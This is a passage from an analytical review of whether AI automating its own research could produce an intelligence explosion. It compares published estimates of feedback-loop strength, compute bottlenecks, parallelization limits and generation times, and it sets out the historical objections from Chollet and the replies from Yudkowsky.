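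Progress on the index can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in April 2026 by comparing straight lines with several kinds of curve and with separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The arrival of reasoning models drove most of the acceleration it found. People developed the training methods behind those models, and a new method can raise the pace for a while without any feedback loop. METR's baseline period already includes the switch to reasoning models, which makes the switch a less likely explanation for METR's result.

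Any further acceleration may become harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. It is expensive to build long tasks and to time skilled people doing them.

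## Estimates of whether the feedback can sustain itself

METR found that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but not whether progress would keep speeding up if the company stopped hiring and buying chips. That depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which is how much further improvement each improvement produces. Acceleration sustains itself if the strength is above 1. Published estimates range from about 0.1 to well above 1, largely because researchers use different values for a few poorly measured quantities.

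### How to calculate the strength of a loop

Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three links:

1. Better algorithms make AI more capable.
2. More capable AI adds to research effort.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms.

Each link has an elasticity, and the strength of the loop is the product of the three. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 2 percent, each percent of capability adds 0.5 percent to research effort, and each percent of effort eventually improves algorithms by 0.8 percent. The strength is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. The first 1 percent improvement leads to another 0.8 percent, then 0.64 percent, and the improvements keep shrinking until they die out at a total of 5 percent. With a strength of 1.2, each improvement would be larger than the one before.

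The three elasticities are multiplied together, so a low value for any one of them weakens the feedback loop. The third, r, measures the returns to research and already accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

### Returns estimated from past progress

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce, so r alone measures the strength of the feedback loop. In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated r by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs, the same calculation used for computer chips. Their estimates range from 1 to 4.

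Tadepalli compares this estimate with others by Davidson and Houlden, by Erdil and colleagues, and by Ho and Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Area | Source | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
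| AI efficiency on fixed tasks | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below it.

A large part of the uncertainty is about what to count as research effort. Tadepalli's central figure for efficiency is a gain of about 2.5 times a year. Dividing it by three growth rates that Tadepalli also reports gives very different answers:

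| Measure of research effort | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 1.2 times | 4.4 |
| Staff of the leading companies | 2.4 times | 1.07 |
| Staff of the leading companies plus compute for experiments | 3.2 times | 0.80 |

The top row makes sense if companies mostly use one another's ideas, and the other two rows make sense if they mostly use their own. The periods also differ, since much of the efficiency data covers 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures for the leading companies start in late 2022, when hiring rose sharply.

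### A threshold of 15 percent per ECI point

AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the loop's current strength. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They estimate how algorithms affect capability from the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

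They have almost no evidence on the remaining link, from capability to research effort, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 ECI points is enough to double research effort, or about 15 percent more effort per point (closer to 17 percent without their logarithmic approximation). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

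The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. If that is the gain over the 16 points, it amounts to two doublings, or an eighth of a doubling (about 9 percent) per point. The strength of the loop is then 4.5 × 1/8, or 0.56.

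Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only engineers' work, which is one part of research effort. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and they believe the effect of each point is growing. If the entire gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, for example, each of those points added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The loop could therefore have become self-sustaining recently even if the average for the whole period is below the threshold.

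They suggest a second method that needs no surveys. If a company spends its money where it does the most good, the share of its research budget that goes to running AI researchers indicates how much AI labor contributes. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is worth about 16 to 35 percent more copies of a model. With r at 1, the strength of the loop is the budget share multiplied by a number between 1 and 2, so AI labor would have to take up somewhere between half and all of the research budget before the loop could sustain itself. No AI company publishes this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting level.

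Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026). They write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a strength above 1 might not last. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's compute to zero would double overall efficiency, and then the acceleration would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also point out that the loop needs only the abilities useful for AI research. Algorithmic progress could therefore accelerate even if AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy did not grow any faster.

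### How one input changes the verdict

The assumption that algorithms improve threefold a year comes from a study of pretraining. Another estimate, covering the whole process of building a model, is tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, r becomes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls from 15 percent per ECI point to about 7 percent. The estimate of 9 percent is then above the threshold instead of below it.

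The table repeats the calculation for several rates of algorithmic progress. The last two columns show how strong the loop is if AI has quadrupled research effort over the 16 points, and if AI has only doubled it.

| Algorithmic gain per year | r | Effort quadrupled | Effort doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 3 times | 1 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
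| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

With a fourfold gain from AI, the loop passes the threshold once algorithms improve about sevenfold a year, but even a tenfold yearly improvement is too slow if the gain is only twofold. The tenfold estimate overstates the loop's strength if research effort grew more than threefold over the same period, which is plausible because the use of coding agents has risen quickly.

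### The skeptics' estimates

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, writes that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That is a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, below the 0.56 estimated by Cunningham and colleagues, although Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites their model.

The most likely explanation is that he credits AI with a smaller gain. If we keep r at 1 and 4.5 ECI points per doubling of efficiency, a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 means AI has made research effort only 1.3 to 1.6 times as large over the 16 points. Technical workers in METR's survey gave a similar range, saying AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A lower r could produce the same result. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues deliberately used a gain they consider too high and still ended up below the threshold.

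Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration, and METR published its assessment of Anthropic less than six weeks later. In the same model, a loop with a strength below 1 can't accelerate by itself, but it amplifies the growth that comes from hiring and new chips. As a rough estimate, if those inputs grow at a steady rate, a loop of strength s eventually makes overall progress 1/(1−s) times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

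| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace, compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |

So if AI is responsible for most of a doubling at Anthropic, Naam's range is probably too low for that company. However, a strength of 0.5 would be enough for that doubling, so the strength needn't be above 1. One unusually good generation of models could also raise the pace for a while, whatever the long-run strength. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

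*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes a related argument that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas made in November. They found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model of the feedback and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

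Like El Louadi's argument about rising costs, the growing difficulty of finding ideas is a reason to expect a weaker feedback loop. But the loop could still sustain itself if AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

Smith contrasts these arguments with one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is much like mathematics, where AI improved suddenly. In both, many results come from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighboring fields, and AI can practice on problems whose answers it can check. If Patel is right, the link from capability to research effort could strengthen sharply within a few generations of models, and estimates based on the past two years would miss it. But Epoch AI's test with SDPO suggests that AI research is harder to practice than mathematics, because testing an idea takes expensive experiments with noisy results.

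### Two conditions that both have to hold

The simplest models treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak AI can replace any researcher. Tadepalli objects that by the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks.

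If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks can substitute for one another, AI that can do half of all research tasks could make research at most about six times as productive, even if it did its half instantly and for free. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks. Acceleration therefore requires the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability to both be above 1.

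The efficiency returns are the 1.07 in the earlier tables. To estimate the capability returns, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon. In natural logarithms, the calculation goes like this:

1. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is a growth rate of 1.93 a year. Software accounts for 46 percent of that, or 0.89.
2. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The human-only share of research therefore shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.89, or about 1.16.
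3. People can concentrate on the tasks that are left, so the ceiling on research output rises faster than the human-only share shrinks. Dividing 1.16 by 0.39, a number that depends on how well tasks substitute for one another, gives just under 3.
4. Research staff grows at a rate of 0.86. Dividing by this gives capability returns of 3.45.

The second step is the least certain. The figure of 1.31 describes how research time is divided between long and short tasks, and it is based on only 15 METR test tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while much real research takes weeks. Still, the capability returns stay above 1, at about 1.4, with the lowest value Tadepalli considers for this figure. They are about the same if tasks can't substitute for one another at all. They fall below 1, to about 0.5, only if both are assumed.

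The efficiency returns have much less margin, since cutting them by about 6 percent would put them at the threshold. Tadepalli's central figure for efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates. One of these is only about 9 percent a year because it leaves out every gain that depends on larger scale. Dropping that estimate would raise the returns from 1.07 to about 1.26, and using it alone would lower them to 0.1.

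To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24 percent.

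These results look more favorable to an explosion than those of Cunningham and colleagues, though both use an r close to 1. They differ mainly in the period they cover. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement in AI adds to research now, when people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's conditions describe the eventual outcome if present trends continue and the human share of the work keeps shrinking toward zero. It could well be that the loop is too weak to sustain itself today but will become strong enough later.

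Tadepalli's model leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could slow research. It also treats an AI with better research judgment than any person as merely more efficient, so it could underestimate how much such an AI would speed up research.

### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

Cotra draws a much more dramatic conclusion from METR's result, writing that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She argues that better AI will speed up researchers more, and faster researchers will produce better AI sooner. If staff at Anthropic already get about ten days of work done in one, the next generation of models should speed them up further, and the generation after that should arrive even earlier.

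Cotra points out that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the pace at double. For the pace to rise further, that contribution has to grow even faster, which is equivalent to a loop strength above 1.

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on whether the feedback can sustain itself. Suppose AI progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and the pace then changes by a fixed percentage each time AI advances by as much as it once did in a year.

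| Change in pace per old year of progress | Progress after six months | Progress after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% slower | 0.9 old years | 1.7 old years |
| No change | 1 | 2 |
| 20% faster | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Twice as fast | 1.7 | Infinite after about 9 months |

All four rows start from the doubling that METR found. Superintelligence within a year looks likely only if compounding is close to that in the last row, and we can't tell which row applies from one comparison of two periods. Even the last row can't happen exactly as described, because each cycle of the feedback loop takes some time.

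The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, also changed its forecasts because of METR's result. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI, even if it had to rely on the AI alone. Before METR's report, the group's most bullish member gave this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

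Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modeling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. Their forecast also depends on METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and Anthropic has redacted the reasons for that estimate. But forecasters have had to revise their estimates toward faster progress before. In a METR study from August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the pace of combined growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency would triple by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8 percent.

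### The case that automation could outrun diminishing returns

GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, argues in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that an explosion should be taken seriously, and its case doesn't rely on one measured doubling. It notes that only thousands of researchers work on the most advanced AI. Because companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and their number could grow as they build better successors. GovAI says preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome both diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate.

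GovAI argues that automation is coming quickly, citing Anthropic's report that AI did 26 percent of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. For now, though, the remaining 74 percent matters more. In Tadepalli's model, AI that could do only 26 percent of the tasks would at most roughly double research output, however many copies a company ran. The real gain may be larger because AI also helps people with the rest of their work. The millions of extra researchers become useful only as the human share gets much smaller.

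GovAI also uses a looser definition of an intelligence explosion, years of progress in months or less, which does not require a loop strength above 1. In the earlier example of a one-time, 32-fold jump in the pace of software progress, three years of progress would take five or six weeks. Even if growth then slowed, as Naam and Garicano and Imas would expect, governments would have had only weeks to respond.

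## Computing power, serial work and time as limits

Researchers estimated r, the returns to research, from years in which AI companies were both hiring people and buying chips. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of AI systems doing research would grow while the number of chips stayed fixed, and some steps would still have to wait for others to finish. The feedback could therefore stall even if r was well above 1 in the past.

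### Whether thinking can replace experiments

More efficient software lets more AI researchers run, but it doesn't add chips for their experiments. Whether this slows progress depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it doesn't. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If research labor L and experimental compute K are equally important, a standard formula is

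research effort = (½L^s + ½K^s)^(1/s), where s = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(LK). The table starts with one unit of each input and shows total research effort when only labor grows.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | just under 2 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

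When σ is 0.5, even multiplying labor by ten thousand doesn't quite double research effort, because the researchers have far more ideas than they can test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for the feedback loop. If labor and compute are substitutes, an explosion needs only the usual condition, r above 1. At σ = 1, with both inputs equally important, r has to be above 2. If the two inputs are complements, research effort stops growing, and progress can speed up only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

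They then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated σ was 2.58, meaning that each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6 percent more compute per employee. Compute and researchers therefore look like strong substitutes.

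But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models, not just more compute. If a company has 100 times as much research compute as before, but its largest model also takes 100 times as much to train, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu's alternative specification therefore counts near-frontier experiments. These became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. With this specification, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is within the margin of error of zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labor and experiments are perfect complements.

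So the same companies' data support opposite conclusions, depending on what researchers need compute for. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As a result, the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changes in their data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, in which about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true one was constant, but if it changed over time, the estimate for frontier experiments could be badly wrong. The finding that labor and compute are substitutes also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different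 method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89.

Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive with people, but companies could vary the amount of AI labor instead. An even cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

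### Learning more from smaller experiments

One reply to the compute objection is that better researchers can learn more from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. Scaling laws already let developers predict some properties of large models from small ones.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments raises the level of research effort but doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, experiments would have to keep getting more informative as AI improved.

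Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models direct research on eight tasks, such as selecting training data, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' score with less than half as much compute, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

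Jaffe and Sherburn added this trend to Cunningham and colleagues' model. If AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers, the feedback would sustain itself across most of the plausible range of assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to people, the feedback would be too weak to sustain itself whenever experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget.

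The reply's weak point is that small experiments can mislead. GovAI gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its gains are large in big training runs but relatively small in little ones, so researchers who tested only small models would have underestimated it. *TasteVal* can't show whether AI avoids this mistake. The models chose well among small experiments, but every task fit on a single chip and had quick, reliable scoring, so none required predicting what would work at full size.

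The models' final results on the benchmark, however, improved at a steady pace, with no sign of acceleration. In a sample of 540 submissions, Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature. When they hid the scoring rule in four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, but with so few tasks that could be chance.

If labor and compute are strong complements, and small experiments don't keep getting more informative, a shortage of compute prevents an explosion from software alone. Progress would still continue as companies added chips, and an explosion could come later if AI sped up chip production enough to relieve the shortage.

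### How much research can happen at once

In *TasteVal*, a multiplier of two means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip. Adding a second chip wouldn't necessarily halve the time, because it lets researchers run more experiments at once but doesn't give them more time to learn from one result before planning the next experiment.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) turns this into a general limit. A company that doubles all its factories and workers can make twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice, but doing the same research twice is mostly worthless. More researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results.

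The usual growth equation allows for some duplicated work, but it still implies that enough researchers can make progress as fast as you like. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers would double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times.

Trammell concludes that only a finite amount of research effort is useful at any moment. Better methods can raise this limit, whereas the serial share in Amdahl's law is fixed. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell thinks that methods usually improved quickly enough in the past that a lack of researchers was the bigger problem. If so, historical estimates of r are weak evidence of what happens when researchers suddenly become plentiful.

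There are then three possibilities:

- **No delay.** Methods of working in parallel improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort, and the usual models hold.
- **A slower explosion.** The methods fall behind the supply of research effort but still improve fast enough for progress to keep speeding up.
- **No explosion.** The methods improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

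The accelerating example with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4 shows how narrow the middle case can be. If the company already has more AI researchers than it can use, the ceiling determines how much effort is useful.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software efficiency | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 100% or more | 7% shorter |
| 87% | 3% shorter |
| 74% | the same |
| 41% | 11% longer |

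In this example, no explosion occurs if the ceiling rises by 74 percent or less per doubling. With higher returns to research, the ceiling could rise more slowly and still allow an explosion. Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises in practice.

The ceiling could take effect gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits Trammell with the idea that a growing population of AI researchers would do the easiest tasks to split up first. The remaining tasks would be harder to share, so λ would fall as the population grew. In the example, acceleration would end once λ dropped to 0.4. GovAI also warns that economists have tested their models on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates of an intelligence explosion.

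Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together, because copies of an AI need no training and can share code and experiment logs directly. There would still be a limit, though, and a fast-growing population of copies could reach it.

But copies of one model share its biases. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. He considers shared biases a severe limitation today, but thinks further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Individual AIs doing research may also get smarter, which would speed up progress even if their number stayed the same.

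Trammell proposes looking for the ceiling by giving larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, faster to train. Researchers would measure how much progress each population made in a fixed period and at what size extra agents mostly repeated work or got in one another's way. They could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see whether that size increased.

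Larger populations of agents would probably get further in the same time and reach improvements that are harder to make, and the resulting slowdown could be mistaken for a problem with teamwork. Comparing how long each population takes to reach the same target would help separate these two causes. Each agent would also need its own compute for experiments, or the test would partly measure a shortage of chips.

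A limit on parallel work could delay or prevent an intelligence explosion, depending on how fast the limit rises. It doesn't restrict how capable AI eventually becomes, because research continues at whatever speed the limit allows.

### The time needed to build a successor

Even perfectly coordinated researchers have to finish a better system before they can use it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an August 2026 paper by Toby Ord for the research group Forethought, calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time. The usual growth equation leaves it out because it assumes that every small gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one.

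Leaving out the minimum time each cycle takes makes a singularity look easier to reach than it is. If there is such a minimum, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite gain, so the total gain by that date is finite too.

The table compares four loops that start at a capability of 1 and take three months for their first cycle. In the third loop, each cycle is 20 percent shorter than the one before. The fourth is the same, except that no cycle can take less than a month.

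| Months | Fixed cycle, doubling each time | Fixed cycle, gains of 2, 4, 8, 16 times and so on | Shrinking cycle, doubling each time | Shrinking cycle with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 16 | 1,024 | 128 | 64 |
| 14 | 16 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 256 |
| 15 | 32 | 32,768 | infinite | 512 |
| 24 | 256 | 69 billion | – | 262,144 |

In the loop with a fixed cycle and growing gains, capability rises faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity. The shrinking cycle takes it to infinity after 15 months, since 3 + 2.4 + 1.92 and so on adds up to 15. The date would be the same even if each cycle added only a fixed amount instead of doubling capability. The shortening of the cycle therefore makes a singularity possible, as long as the gains don't shrink too quickly.

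If a cycle can't take less than a month, the loop accelerates for most of the first year and then settles into doubling every month. That steady exponential growth is a factor of 4,096 a year, compared with 16 at the original pace. Ord considers a similar sequence quite plausible for AI, in which growth would speed up as machines took over the work, continue at a fast but steady rate once the cycle could get no shorter, and then level off.

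A minimum generation time thus rules out a singularity and can cut an acceleration short, but it doesn't prevent enormous gains, because it limits only the speed of progress. Progress could level off for other reasons, such as the physical limits of silicon chips, the limits of what neural networks can do on them, or a lack of training data, possibly far below the highest intelligence that is physically possible.

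### What sets the minimum today

Some feedback loops are much faster than others. An agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, though the gains would probably run out soon if the underlying model stayed the same. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

Training is the main delay in developing new models. According to GovAI, a training run can take three months or more. Suppose a cycle consists of two weeks of research, two months of training and two weeks of testing. If AI did the research instantly, the cycle would still take two and a half months. If better algorithms also halved the training time, it would take a month and a half. But a company might prefer to use the better algorithms to train a more capable model for the full two months, which would keep the cycle at two and a half months.

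GovAI calculates that after full automation, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if only diminishing returns slowed it. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so the ninth takes only about two weeks. A company that needs three months to train a model can't train a new one for every doubling. Each new model would have to bring several doublings at once, or most of the gains would have to come from changes that don't need a full training run.

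Companies can keep improving a model after its main training, and they can make it cheaper to run without retraining it. GovAI says it is unclear how far these methods can go.

A company can use a new model in its own research long before releasing it to the public, so deployment may add little time. Testing takes longer, but its length is partly a choice. GovAI suggests that governments could require independent evaluations before companies use new models internally, which would set a minimum length for the cycle even if training became very fast.

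Ord suggests that governments might also require companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning. Public release dates are a poor substitute because a company may start using a model to build the next one before releasing it.

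## The objection that no explosion has been observed

Some people conclude that an intelligence explosion will never happen because nobody has seen one, even though people have pooled their intelligence for thousands of years and machines have helped to design machines for decades. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of objections on the forum LessWrong, quotes the chip executive T. J. Rodgers, who compared technological singularities to extraterrestrial life: "if it were there, we would have seen it by now". The list's only reply is "Not true", with no supporting argument.

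What we can conclude from not seeing aliens depends on where we have looked. It is excellent evidence that nobody has built a city on the Moon, but it tells us almost nothing about distant galaxies. The same goes for explosions, as the objection shows when written out in full:

1. If intelligence explosions were possible, one would have started by now, because the right conditions have existed for long enough.
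2. None has started.
3. So intelligence explosions are impossible, or at least very unlikely.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and hardly anyone claims that an explosion in the strict sense has happened. The dispute is about whether the right conditions have existed. The three main versions of the objection point to different conditions:

| Version | Conditions that should have been enough | What happened |
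|---|---|---|
| Civilization | Billions of people use science and technology to improve science and technology | Steady progress |
| Companies | Firms use their own products to design better ones | Growth slowed as the firms got larger |
| AI laboratories | AI helps to build better AI | Fast progress, but no runaway |

### Billions of minds

The civilization version comes from Chollet's November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that very little of a person's intelligence is in the brain. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have met few intellectual challenges. Most of what people can do today comes from language, books, tools and other people. He therefore thinks superhuman AI will be built by civilization as a whole, which has long been improving its own problem-solving. He expects better brains to change this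 process no more than earlier aids to thinking did.

Chollet also thinks that the process has produced only linear progress. He estimates that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, despite exponentially growing resources. He argues that other self-improving systems, such as robots that make better robots and empires that use conquered land to conquer more, all eventually meet bottlenecks or provoke opposition.

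Yudkowsky replied point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He considers it obvious from world economic output that self-improving systems can grow exponentially. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but also disagrees with Chollet on this point. Barak writes that science has accelerated precisely because scientific advances help produce further advances. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers.

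This reply is weaker than it looks, because an economy that grows exponentially has a constant percentage growth rate and so is not exploding either. Yudkowsky also broadly agrees that science has not sped up recently, though he blames human bureaucracies. The long acceleration of world population that Kremer described is a better counterexample to Chollet, because the percentage growth rate itself rose for thousands of years.

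Yudkowsky's more important reply is that civilization never had the conditions for an intelligence explosion. People could improve their tools and knowledge but could not enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or copy their best researchers. Every child has to start learning from scratch. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky points out that all the gains from farming, science and computers came without such improvements to the brain. An AI could use its gains to improve the system that does its thinking.

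Chollet anticipated this reply and wrote that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky tests the claim by imagining AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast but have ordinary computers. He guesses that they might make progress 50 times as fast, whereas Chollet's view implies that the pace would hardly change.

The guess of 50 is high, because by Amdahl's law it implies that researchers spend only about 2 percent of their time on things that faster thinking can't shorten. If experiments took up a fifth of their time, progress could be at most five times as fast. Even a fivefold speedup would mean that brains are a significant bottleneck, so Yudkowsky's point still holds. But a fivefold or 50-fold jump in pace can happen without any further acceleration, so the thought experiment doesn't show that an explosion would follow.

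Human minds also combine poorly. In a 1999 chess game, the champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes this to speech being a slow link between brains. If he is right, billions of people together have much less than a billion times one person's intelligence, and the absence of an intelligence explosion among them is weaker evidence against one among machines that can exchange information faster.

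The game also weakens the case for an intelligence explosion from millions of AI copies, because it suggests that large numbers do not easily make up for a lack of ability. Teams of AI agents have had similar trouble on tasks that are hard to divide.

### Human evolution as a counterexample

Yudkowsky asks why Chollet's argument would not also rule out humans. The smartest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but it would be wrong to infer that no primate could reach the Moon. An observer five million years ago could have made the same mistaken argument from absence, since animals had been using their brains for hundreds of millions of years without inventing anything as complicated as a wheel.

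In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky uses human evolution as evidence that better minds bring large returns. The brain uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19 percent, and extra thinking were worth little, selection would tend to favor keeping the brain's output the same and using the saved energy elsewhere, for example in the immune system. Brains would then have shrunk as they became more efficient. But human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better "software" must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

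Evolution also doesn't seem to have slowed down. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each improvement had been much harder than the last. Yudkowsky calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", partly because the pressure to become more intelligent probably increased over time.

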